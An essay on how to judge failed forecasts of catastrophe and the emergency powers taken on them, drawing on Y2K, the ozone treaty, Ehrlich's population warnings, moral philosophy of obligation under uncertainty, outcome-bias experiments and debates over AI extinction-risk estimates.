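A forecaster whose catastrophe has not arrived can say that only the date was wrong. If so, the rest of the forecast should fit once the date is corrected. The doomsday equation failed this test. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner repeated the calculation with figures for 1972 and again got 2026. *Hominid evolution* (2010) later moved the date to about 2040, and the new curve agreed well with the record before 2000. That curve gives the population as 240 billion divided by the number of years left until the new date, which is 16 billion people for 2025, nearly twice the real number. Growth kept slowing while the equation required it to speed up, so the equation was false as a forecast.

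Yakovenko, a physicist, accepts that the old pattern of population growth ended after 2000. His curve for the years since 1700 would reach infinity in 2030, but he replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people that year, followed by a decline. The World Bank's figure for 2025 was 8.22 billion, and the population had grown by about 75 million in a year, so it has probably passed his peak already. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084. Yakovenko allows that the decline may start a decade or two after 2030, but argues that such a delay would be tiny on the scale of human history.

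That is a reasonable attitude for a historian of the last twelve thousand years, but not for a government that had restricted births until the peak, because twenty extra years would cover most of a woman's childbearing life. A government that wants to keep an emergency power past a deadline should treat the new date as a new forecast and show evidence for it. Otherwise it could keep the power indefinitely by moving the date each time.

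### A probability and one outcome

In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and would take 2000 for 1900. People feared that this fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, would make banks, power grids and hospitals fail together on 1 January 2000. In July 1998 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, gave his university's departments these odds for what might happen in Britain:

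- a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours
- a 15 percent chance of lesser but still significant disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities
- a 60 percent chance of indirect harm from business failures abroad
- a 20 percent chance of no measurable damage to the economy

The outcome was close to the last of these, to which Anderson had given one chance in five. Events with that probability are common, so the quiet new year was evidence against his odds but did not refute them. If a sceptic had put the chance of no measurable damage at 90 percent, an observer who had trusted the two equally should afterwards think the sceptic's odds four and a half times as likely to be right as Anderson's.

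The same probability can justify one measure and not another. Anderson treated his 5 percent as a rough order of magnitude, high enough to justify a contingency plan. Making a plan takes little effort, so a low probability is enough to justify it. The British government also had a Cold War scheme to cut off most telephones in an emergency, keeping lines open for officials and other priority users. Anderson thought that using it at the new year would spread panic, shut down businesses and eventually cause power failures. One medical practice had identified more than 200 patients who relied on their telephones for urgent help. A 5 percent chance of disruption could not justify a measure that was itself likely to cause an emergency.

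The usual way to check a forecaster's probabilities is to collect many forecasts and see whether events given a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time. Nobody could do this for Y2K, which happened only once, but Anderson could examine the equipment. Cambridge's departments and colleges listed their systems and tested them or asked the suppliers. By December 1999 they had found no bug that would have seriously disrupted the university's work, even if everyone had ignored it until January. Anderson had bought a secluded country house in 1996 partly because of the bug, but he now concluded that the risks to Britain were minor.

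### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

When people prepare well for a danger, little happens, and many conclude that the danger was never serious and the preparations were a waste. This preparedness paradox can make people less willing to prepare next time, or persuade them to stop a measure that is still working. An article in The Conversation criticizes climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination for citing Y2K as evidence against trusting experts. The same problem arises when people stay at home because of a pandemic model's warning. The biologist Robert Wyman (2003) feared that complacency about population could derail the efforts that were lowering birth rates. Population growth has continued to slow since then, so either the complacency did not set in or it did little harm.

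The paradox also gives forecasters who were wrong a convenient excuse. The economist John Quiggin points out in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that people who recommended expensive preparations ran little risk of blame, because if little went wrong they could credit the preparations. Deciding whether Y2K was a false alarm or an averted danger requires evidence about what would have happened without those preparations.

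Quiggin compares those who spent heavily on preparing for Y2K with those who spent little. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and the world spent perhaps as much as 500 billion US dollars. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Much of eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States were also unprepared. None of these groups suffered serious failures. Anderson had noticed the same contrast before the event. Large British companies were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. Because they used similar equipment, he concluded that they could not both be right.

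American officials suggested afterwards that the unprepared countries had depended less on computers. Quiggin finds this absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble. A better explanation, given in The Conversation, is that software makers distributed their corrections worldwide, which protected even customers who had done nothing. Quiggin replies that this does not fit the official claim that every organisation had to check its own devices in detail, and asks why Australia didn't rely on corrections from elsewhere too.

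His reply is a good argument against much of Australia's spending. It does not show that the world could have ignored the bug, because if every country had waited for others to make corrections, nobody would have made any. The Cambridge survey supports both points. Manufacturers supplied corrections for all the major equipment that needed them, including medical scanners, so the university benefited from work done elsewhere. But the systems that nobody could correct would have caused only inconvenience. For example, someone could have replaced a failed electronic door lock with an ordinary one in half an hour.

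Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear before 2000 began. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as companies began using dates in 2000 for their accounts. There were no reports of critical systems failing that year, and Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This is too confident for rare events. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was one, there was still a 37 percent chance of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would then imply about two in 2000. Two such failures would still have been far from the collapse of civilisation, so the lack of reported critical failures in 1999 was good evidence against the extreme forecasts.

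Quiggin thought most organisations should have waited and repaired systems as they failed, except for a few critical ones. The evidence supports him on small businesses, and a law forcing them all to prepare would mostly have wasted their money. The evidence for his view is much weaker for software makers and banks. Anderson had worked for a bank whose accounting system would have started to fail 180 days before the new year, first on its 180-day deposits, and the bank eventually spent a fortune fixing it. Y2K was probably a false alarm for most of the people who prepared for it, but preparation probably prevented serious failures at some of the firms they depended on.

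### The world without the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine there and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and later tightened the treaty to require that production end almost entirely.

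CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so no country can serve as a comparison. Scientists have instead used computer models of a world without the treaty. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA modeled a world in which production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3 percent a year. In the model, 17 percent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065, compared with 1980. By about 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

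The ozone models of a world that never existed rest on chemistry that scientists tested separately, so they don't simply repeat their makers' assumptions. Laboratory experiments measured how fast chlorine destroys ozone. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the thinning layer over Antarctica and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Modellers can also enter the real emissions and check the result against measured ozone, then change the emissions and keep the chemistry the same. Nobody had a comparable model for Y2K of how millions of different programs would fail and affect one another.

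Timing also helps show whether a forecast was wrong or the danger was averted. Serious damage to the ozone layer had appeared before the Montreal Protocol took effect, so the danger was more than a prediction. After CFC production was cut, chlorine in the ozone layer peaked in the late 1990s and slowly declined, as the chemistry implied, and ozone began to recover. In 2018 scientists noticed that one of the banned CFCs was declining more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal production. Y2K had one main deadline, which came after most of the work was finished, so nobody could observe whether the danger grew when people did less about it and shrank when they did more.

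The weakest part of the ozone counterfactual is the assumption about emissions. Americans had already cut their use of CFC sprays in the 1970s, and some governments and companies might have gone further without a treaty. Production might have grown by less than 3 percent a year. But CFCs remain in the atmosphere for roughly fifty to a hundred years, so even constant production would have kept adding to the total for decades. Slower growth would have delayed and reduced the damage, but the warning would still not have been a false alarm.

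The Montreal Protocol averted this danger without emergency powers or a world government. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and left each member to enforce the cuts under its own laws. The ozone case is therefore strong evidence for acting on a well-supported warning, but no evidence that such action requires concentrated power. It also shows why a government should not drop a measure merely because the danger has receded. If factories resumed large-scale production of CFCs, chlorine levels would rise again.

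## Whether a justified decision becomes wrong when the forecast fails

The warning about the ozone layer was sound, but Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine was false, and forced sterilisation did great harm without preventing the deaths he predicted. Whether he was wrong to recommend it is a separate question. In a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a character named Coria argues that he was not. Her argument has five premises:

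1. Ehrlich had good reason to expect a catastrophe. He extended the trends of his time, and most forecasters did not think the harvests that proved him wrong were possible.
2. If he had been right, mass sterilisation would have been the only way to prevent the catastrophe.
3. In a crisis, a government may do things for the public good that would violate people's rights if a private person did them, as long as it keeps within its constitution.
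4. Ehrlich took his case to the government, which considered it and agreed.
5. People who do the best they can with what they know do nothing wrong, however badly things turn out.

Coria compares Ehrlich to someone who hugs a friend and sets off an aneurysm they didn't know the friend had. In her view, people who want to do better than Ehrlich need to be smarter, not more moral.

She judges Ehrlich by what he knew, but governments by what happened. She calls the governments that sterilised people bad because they caused great suffering for no benefit, and she would have called them good if they had averted a real catastrophe. It is hard to see why the standards should differ, since officials are no more able than Ehrlich was to act on facts they do not have.

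Another character protests that Coria's argument could justify anything. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, finds it hard to state a middle position between Coria's view and minarchism, the view that the state should do little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. Taxes and quarantines would also violate people's rights if a private person imposed them. Anyone who accepts them agrees that governments may sometimes override rights, and needs a reason to reject forced sterilisation.

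### The facts and the evidence

Coria's claim that Ehrlich did nothing wrong depends on what "wrong" means when people do not know the facts. In *Living with Uncertainty*, the philosopher Zimmerman compares three answers. On the Objective View, people ought to do whatever is in fact best. On the Subjective View, they ought to do whatever they believe is best. On the Prospective View, which Zimmerman defends, they ought to do what is best in light of their evidence. Every emergency measure taken in a false alarm was wrong on the Objective View, because doing nothing would have been better, but some of those measures were right on the Prospective View.

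Zimmerman's main argument uses a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson made well known in 1991. A doctor, Jill, can give a patient with a skin complaint one of three drugs. She knows that drug B would partly cure him. She also knows that one of the other two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, gives Zimmerman's figures for the value of each result:

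| Treatment | What Jill's evidence shows | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 50 percent chance of a complete cure (50), 50 percent chance of death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| **Drug B** | Certain partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| **Drug C** | The same as for drug A | −25 | −100 |
| **No drug** | Certain permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone thinks Jill should give drug B. Yet she knows it is not the best drug, so on the Objective View she would be doing something she knows to be wrong. Zimmerman concludes that the Objective View is mistaken.

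Defenders of the Objective View can reply that blame and wrongdoing are different. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that people who take a foolish risk and get away with it may deserve blame, but have done nothing wrong. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, answers with the case of a doctor driving to a patient. One road will take 30 minutes. Two other roads will take 25 minutes and two hours, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. If the doctor tosses a coin between those two and gets the fast one, the patient is better off but could reasonably be angry about the gamble. Zimmerman thinks the doctor has wronged the patient. By the same reasoning, a government that ignores a credible warning has wronged its citizens even if no disaster comes. The Prospective View therefore condemns some failures to act that turn out to be harmless, as well as excusing some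 emergency measures that turn out to be unnecessary.

Smith objects that Zimmerman's argument would also defeat his own Prospective View. She imagines another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. The patient may lose the use of a foot if Harry does nothing, and the use of a hand if he gives her either of two treatments. Harry has no idea how likely these outcomes are, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the worst result. If so, Harry would knowingly do what is wrong according to the Prospective View, just as Jill would knowingly do what is wrong according to the Objective View.

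Smith's objection shows that Jill's case cannot prove there is only one correct sense of "ought", not that evidence is irrelevant. One alternative is to accept two senses, one relative to the facts and the other to the evidence. Zimmerman dislikes this because Jill wants a single answer before she acts. An inquiry that looks back on a false alarm does not need a single answer, so it can find both that the country would have been better off without the emergency measure and that the government was right to take it.

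Blame raises a similar problem, which philosophers call moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes a conflict between how people judge particular cases and the Control Principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only for what depends on factors under their control. Suppose two health ministers close their countries' schools on the same evidence of an epidemic. One epidemic kills thousands and the other dies out at the border. The public may praise the first minister and dismiss the second, although they differ only in what the entry calls resultant luck, or luck in how things turn out. If the Control Principle is correct, the ministers deserve the same judgment.

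### How results affect judgments

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments to measure how much the result of a decision changes people's opinion of it. They gave people all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities, so the result was irrelevant to a fair judgment of the decision.

In one experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3, for clearly correct, to −3, for incorrect and inexcusable. In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised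 the rating by 0.70. The researchers asked eight of the students whether results should count, and seven said no, although their own ratings still depended on the results.

People also judged decisions by their results when a fair roulette wheel determined the outcome. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. A government that decides against emergency powers may likewise get more or less credit depending on what happens next.

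Baron and Hershey also tested whether results could outweigh good reasoning. They asked 111 students to imagine another student drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card was red. The other student could draw from a deck that was half red or from one with an unknown mixture. In one version, the other student drew a black card from the unknown deck, sensibly switched to the half-red deck, and lost again. Of the 29 people who read this version, 12 became less willing to let that student choose for them and 3 became more willing. In another version, the student won with the unknown deck, switched anyway, and won again. That switch made less sense, but 13 of 29 became more willing and only 1 became less willing.

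Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, a larger gap than in the original study. Only 44 participants said that results should not count, and their average ratings still differed, at 1.71 and 0.96. Most of the others thought results should count, so many people would not regard this tendency as a bias. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, call it pervasive and note that researchers have also found it in judgments about ethics.

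None of these experiments was about emergency powers, and citizens seldom know as much about a decision as the participants did. Baron and Hershey accept that people can reasonably suspect a bad decision from a bad result when they know little else, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them. Governments often keep the evidence for an emergency secret. When they do, a failed forecast is a good reason to demand the records, but people should judge the decision by what the records contain.

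### Why most justified alarms end quietly

Even a government that judged every danger correctly would often look as if it had panicked, because the probability that justifies acting against a grave danger can be very low. That threshold is *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*), where *C* is the cost of the power, *L* the loss from the catastrophe, and *e* the share of that loss that the power would avert. The formula is the same as in the general argument, except that here the power reduces the damage instead of the risk.

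If *L* is 1,000, *e* is 0.5 and *C* is 20, the threshold is 20 ÷ 500, or 4 percent. A government that acts on a 5 percent danger is right to do so, even though no catastrophe will come 19 times out of 20. If it faces ten unrelated dangers of 10 percent each and acts every time, *C* will total 200 and the expected loss averted will be 500, but the chance that none of the ten catastrophes will happen is still 35 percent. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the government was careless, since a careful government would usually have seen none either.

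This calculation assumes that the government gives the power up afterwards. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the power becomes permanent and does a further 400 units of harm, the power's expected harm, *C*, rises by 20 to 40. The threshold doubles to 8 percent, so a 6 percent danger no longer justifies the power. If the chance of permanence were 20 percent, the threshold would be 20 percent. If permanent rule would do 10,000 units of harm, ten times as much as the catastrophe, a 5 percent chance of it would bring the power's expected harm to 520. That is more than the 500 the power could avert, so even certain catastrophe would not justify it.

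The formula is least useful when the feared loss is enormous. If *L* is a million and the other original figures stay the same, the threshold falls to 0.004 percent, and nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Harry's policy of avoiding the worst possible result does not solve this problem. He had a short list of known results, which people arguing about world government lack. Supporters can describe human extinction and opponents a tyranny that never ends, and the policy would favour whichever side described the worse future.

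### When sincere belief is not enough

A government cannot lower the standard of evidence it must meet by failing to investigate. The Subjective View would allow it to, which is partly why Zimmerman rejects that view. If a belief were enough to make an act right, a conscientious person would have no need to investigate, and even a vile act would be right if the person doing it thought it best. He adds that people can have a duty to gather evidence. If the doctor on the way to the patient passed up a chance to find out which road was slow, that may have been wrong, even if the 30-minute road is now the right choice.

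Coria's defence of Ehrlich is weak on this point. Ehrlich had reason to fear famine in India, but he presented mass starvation as inevitable even though he thought it was too early to judge the new wheat and rice.

A belief can also pass through official channels without being carefully examined. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck for a supposed mental disability. Another character in Alexander's dialogue points out that Buck had made the honour roll at her school, and that her family was probably trying to hide a rape.

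Coria also assumes that mass sterilisation was the only possible remedy. Suppose that a milder measure, such as free contraception, would avert 40 percent of the loss at a cost of 2, while the emergency power would avert 50 percent at a cost of 40, including the risk of permanence. This table gives the total harm for each choice:

| | If the catastrophe comes | If it does not | Expected harm if the chance is 10 percent |
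|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| **Milder measure** | 602 | 2 | 62 |
| **Emergency power** | 540 | 40 | 90 |

Like Jill's drug B, the milder measure is never the best choice in hindsight, because the emergency power does better if the catastrophe comes and doing nothing does better if the catastrophe doesn't come. But the milder measure has the lowest expected harm whenever the chance of catastrophe is between 0.5 and 38 percent. A government that chooses it will face criticism for timidity after a disaster and for waste after a quiet year. India's government had milder measures available, and Thailand was using them successfully in the same decade.

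So far, violations of rights have counted only as part of the cost *C*. Many people think that some rights forbid an act whatever the result of the calculation. *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of a later book by Zimmerman with the same title, argues that the evidence-based view handles such rights badly. In that book Zimmerman replies to Smith by making obligations depend only on the justified beliefs a person actually holds. The reviewer imagines a Nazi doctor who experiments on prisoners and honestly believes that their misery counts for nothing. The prisoners surely have a right not to be treated this way, whatever the doctor believes, but Zimmerman's revised view makes the right depend on whether the doctor appreciates why their suffering matters. Uncertainty about harvests can excuse a mistaken forecast, but it does not affect whether a man may refuse to be sterilised.

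International law treats some rights as absolute in this way. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that the Siracusa Principles interpret, lets governments suspend freedom of movement in an emergency but not the ban on torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The committee that monitors the treaty examines forced sterilisation under that ban. India joined the treaty in 1979, after the Emergency had ended, so it was not bound by the ban at the time.

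Alexander could use a distinction of this kind to take a middle position, in which a government could restrict movement or property for a time, as in a quarantine, but could not permanently take away a person's ability to have children. Coria objects, citing Justice Holmes's statement in *Buck v. Bell* that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered sterilisation. But the vaccination case Holmes relied on, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), upheld a five-dollar fine for a man who refused a smallpox vaccine, and did not allow officials to vaccinate him by force. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since prisoners never get their years back either. Some people would let any right give way if enough lives depended on it. Those who think the right to have children is absolute must hold that the Indian campaign would have been wrong even if Ehrlich's famines had happened.

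The last difficulty is that the people harmed by a decision may have had no say in it. Coria relies on Ehrlich's having put his case to a government, but Ehrlich wanted the US government to press India, and Indian villagers couldn't vote in US elections. During the Emergency, many of the politicians who might have spoken for them were in prison. The formula doesn't show this problem because *C* is a total. A lockdown that also confines the ministers who ordered it may have the same *C* as a sterilisation quota that falls on poor men who need a plot of land, but those men have a much stronger complaint. In *A. and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights objected on similar grounds to Britain's detaining only foreigners. A government can sometimes answer such complaints by sharing the burden or paying compensation, but money can't replace the children a sterilised person wanted to have.

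### Deciding whether to keep the power

A government that keeps an emergency power is making a new decision, with evidence it lacked before. Baron and Hershey object to judging a single past choice by its result, but they agree that results should inform later choices of the same kind, just as a card drawn from the unknown deck is evidence about the rest of the deck.

Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a forecaster's model is correct. If it is, there is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and if it isn't, there is no danger. The chance of catastrophe in the first year is therefore 10 percent, above the 8 percent threshold, so they take the power. The year passes without a catastrophe. In 100 such situations, 80 would have no catastrophe because the model was wrong, and 10 would have none because of luck, even though the model was correct. The chance that the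 model is correct is now 10 in 90, or about 11 percent, and the chance of catastrophe in the second year is about 5.6 percent. That is below the threshold, so if the power does as much harm as before, they should give it up, although they were right to take it.

The quiet year is good evidence in this example because the power only reduces the damage from a catastrophe. If the power could prevent the catastrophe, officials would also have to ask whether it had done so. The cost may also change. Continuing the power is cheaper than starting it because the setup money has already been spent. But if a second year raises the chance that the power becomes permanent from 5 to 10 percent, the expected cost rises by another 20 and the threshold rises to 12 percent.

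The officials who took a power often have a say in whether it ends, and they may fear that ending it will look like an admission of error. Baron and Hershey suspected that people judge their own decisions by results too, and so blame themselves for bad luck. Officials who think a year without a catastrophe proves them wrong have a motive to keep the power until something happens that seems to prove them right. Holmes's reasoning about rent control lets them give up the power without admitting that they were wrong to take it.

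## What failed forecasts say about the next one

A government that gives up an emergency power may soon hear a new warning of catastrophe. Critics will argue that past predictions of doom failed, so this one probably will too. The policy analyst James Lewis applies this argument to artificial intelligence in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS. He calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include a 1964 article announcing an age of famine, the early-1970s belief that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and the fear that oil production was about to peak.

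One of Lewis's examples is doubtful. In 2019 a commentator predicted that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that is roughly the number of deaths governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the commentator was closer to the truth than anyone who expected no pandemic. Even if all of Lewis's examples were sound, they could only justify a lower estimate of the next disaster's probability, and a government would still need to know how much lower.

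### How much five failures prove

Suppose a forecasting method is either informative, meaning 30 percent of its warnings come true, or alarmist, meaning only 2 percent do. If officials think the two are equally likely, they would give its first warning a 16 percent chance of coming true, the average of the two rates.

If a forecasting method is equally likely to be informative, with 30 percent of its warnings coming true, or alarmist, with 2 percent coming true, its next warning has a 16 percent chance of coming true. The probability that five warnings in a row fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, if the method is informative, and 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, if it is alarmist. After five failures, the chance that the method is informative falls from 50 percent to 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.90), or about 16 percent. The chance that the next warning comes true falls from 16 percent to about 6 percent.

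| Failures in a row | Chance that the method is informative | Chance that the next warning comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 16.0 percent |
| 1 | 42 percent | 13.7 percent |
| 3 | 27 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 5 | 16 percent | 6.4 percent |
| 8 | 6 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 20 | 0.1 percent | 2.0 percent |

Whether officials can ignore a 6 percent danger depends on what they would do about it. In the earlier example, the action threshold was 4 percent for a temporary power and 8 percent for one with a small chance of becoming permanent. With the danger at 6 percent after five failures, the officials should still take the temporary power but refuse the one that might become permanent.

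A single success would change the result far more than a single failure. If a sixth warning had come true, there would be about a 74 percent chance that the method is informative and about a 23 percent chance that the next warning comes true. A critic who listed only the five failures would then make the danger look less than a third as likely as it is.

### Which cases belong on the list

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains about people who mention one needless worry, such as an old fear of coffee, and conclude that AI is safe. He answers that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and al-Qaeda. A hand-picked example of a needless worry is almost no evidence, because everybody already knew that some worries are needless. Critics would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

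He admits that people on his own side argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but it is very weak evidence about whether they are wrong about AI.

It can also be hard to say whether an old warning failed. Alexander notes that kings feared coffee houses would become meeting places for revolutionaries, which they did. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, likewise disputes the assumption that earlier opponents of new technologies were wrong.

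In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had imposed a rule and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the suspected danger was not real. Four cases met this standard: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and rules about saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. In about a third of the cases, the danger was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States. In about another third, scientists had not settled the question.

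The study is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. It does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner began with disputed cases rather than a sample of all warnings. They also excluded warnings that regulators never acted on, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Some of the unsettled cases may turn out to be false alarms too.

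### What makes an old failure relevant

A failed forecast is most informative about a new one that depends on the same causal model. The famines predicted for the 1970s did not come, partly because farmers raised their yields much faster than the forecasters expected. That is strong evidence against a new forecast based on the premise that yields cannot rise, but little evidence against a warning that a virus could escape from a laboratory, because that risk does not depend on farming.

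Forecasts that share a model also tend to fail together. The Paddocks and Ehrlich both relied on the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966, so their mistakes were not independent. If five failures all came from one mistaken assumption, they should count as roughly one. The chance that the next warning comes true would then be about 14 percent rather than 6 percent.

When the same person makes the new forecast, it matters what the earlier mistake was. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. They did not, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. Hinton was right that computers would learn to interpret scans,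 and American regulators have approved about a hundred systems that do it. His mistake is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts, by him or anyone else, that infer social effects directly from what a machine can do. Townhall concludes that politicians should not make laws based on such uncertain assumptions, but deciding that no law is needed also relies on a forecast.

A method can be sound even if its best-known result is wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities by comparing the growth in computing power with the amount she thought such an AI would need. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges this about twenty years too late, although most of her disputed assumptions held up. The error was towards too little alarm, and a government that discarded her method because of it would lose a good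 account of what was driving progress.

Incentives can also connect forecasts about unrelated dangers. Lewis points out that frightening stories attract larger audiences, which gives companies and commentators a reason to tell them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues more broadly that so many predictions of technological doom have spread in similar ways that they probably have a common cause. If people would raise the alarm whether or not there was a danger, the alarm by itself should not change officials' estimate of the danger. But a true warning would spread through the same newspapers and websites as a false one, so the common cause is a reason to ignore how popular a warning is. Palladium accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction still has to be judged separately.

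Some warnings are repeated as a danger grows. Alexander imagines someone taking larger and larger doses of an untested drug while a friend says each time that the next dose might not be safe. The person survives 100, 250 and 500 milligrams, then dies at 1,000. The story shows that surviving a small dose is weak evidence about a much larger one, and that a warning that a dose "might" be unsafe isn't a failed forecast just because the person survives. It can't show that a danger exists, because it assumes that some dose is fatal, which is the point in dispute.

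### The reference class problem

Anyone who uses past failures to judge a new forecast must choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as comparable. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives the example of whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. These three classes might give quite different probabilities, and the past cases provide no basis for choosing among them.

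The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the problem of finding comparable past cases is much worse for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it. There is also no theory for calculating the probability. Scientists can estimate how often a large asteroid should hit by counting thousands of small impacts and applying physics, but the risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics.

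That leaves personal judgment, and well-informed people's judgments differ widely. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median answer was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. A measure with an action threshold of 1 percent would be justified only by the experts' figure.

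A forecaster's good record on other questions does not settle whether to trust their forecasts of rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1 percent. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet judges would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the accurate forecaster would score better.

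This argument also weakens the inductive case against worrying about AI. If no past events are a suitable reference class for extinction by AI, then failed warnings about famine and oil are not one either. Lewis can use those warnings to doubt people who predict disasters in general, but they do not establish his conclusion that AI's threat to humanity is nonsense.

An unreliable estimate does not show that the risk is low. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* names the mistake of concluding that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. If an official thinks the true probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, the official should compare the average, about 2.8 percent, with the threshold for action. Nine-tenths of that average comes from the highest figure, and without it the average would be less than 0.4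 percent. Great uncertainty therefore tends to raise the estimate, but it also lets whoever proposes the highest figure decide the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the simple form of the fallacy. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, arguing that a liberal government should not limit it based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favor policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked why policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. The reader added that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI would increase it, as they say it probably would. This is a fair objection. Their principle about freedom is a stronger argument against emergency powers than against ordinary safety rules, which already limit many activities whose exact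 risks are disputed. The principle is also incomplete, because a government that allows a dangerous activity exposes people to a risk they may reasonably reject.

Another reader objected that a forecast may not give the probability the threshold formula needs, which is the chance of catastrophe if the government does *not* take the measure. For an asteroid, that is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable even without the measure, because customers want products that follow instructions. Officials would need to know whether a forecaster's 3 percent chance of extinction allows for that work, or for new laws, before using the figure.

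### Prophecies that nobody survives to record

Anyone who checks the record will find that every past prophecy of human extinction failed, however great the danger was, because nobody would be left to check if one had come true. This selection effect applies only to dangers that could kill everyone. If the famines predicted for the 1970s had come, survivors would have recorded them, so the effect cannot explain why most of the forecasts on Lewis's list failed.

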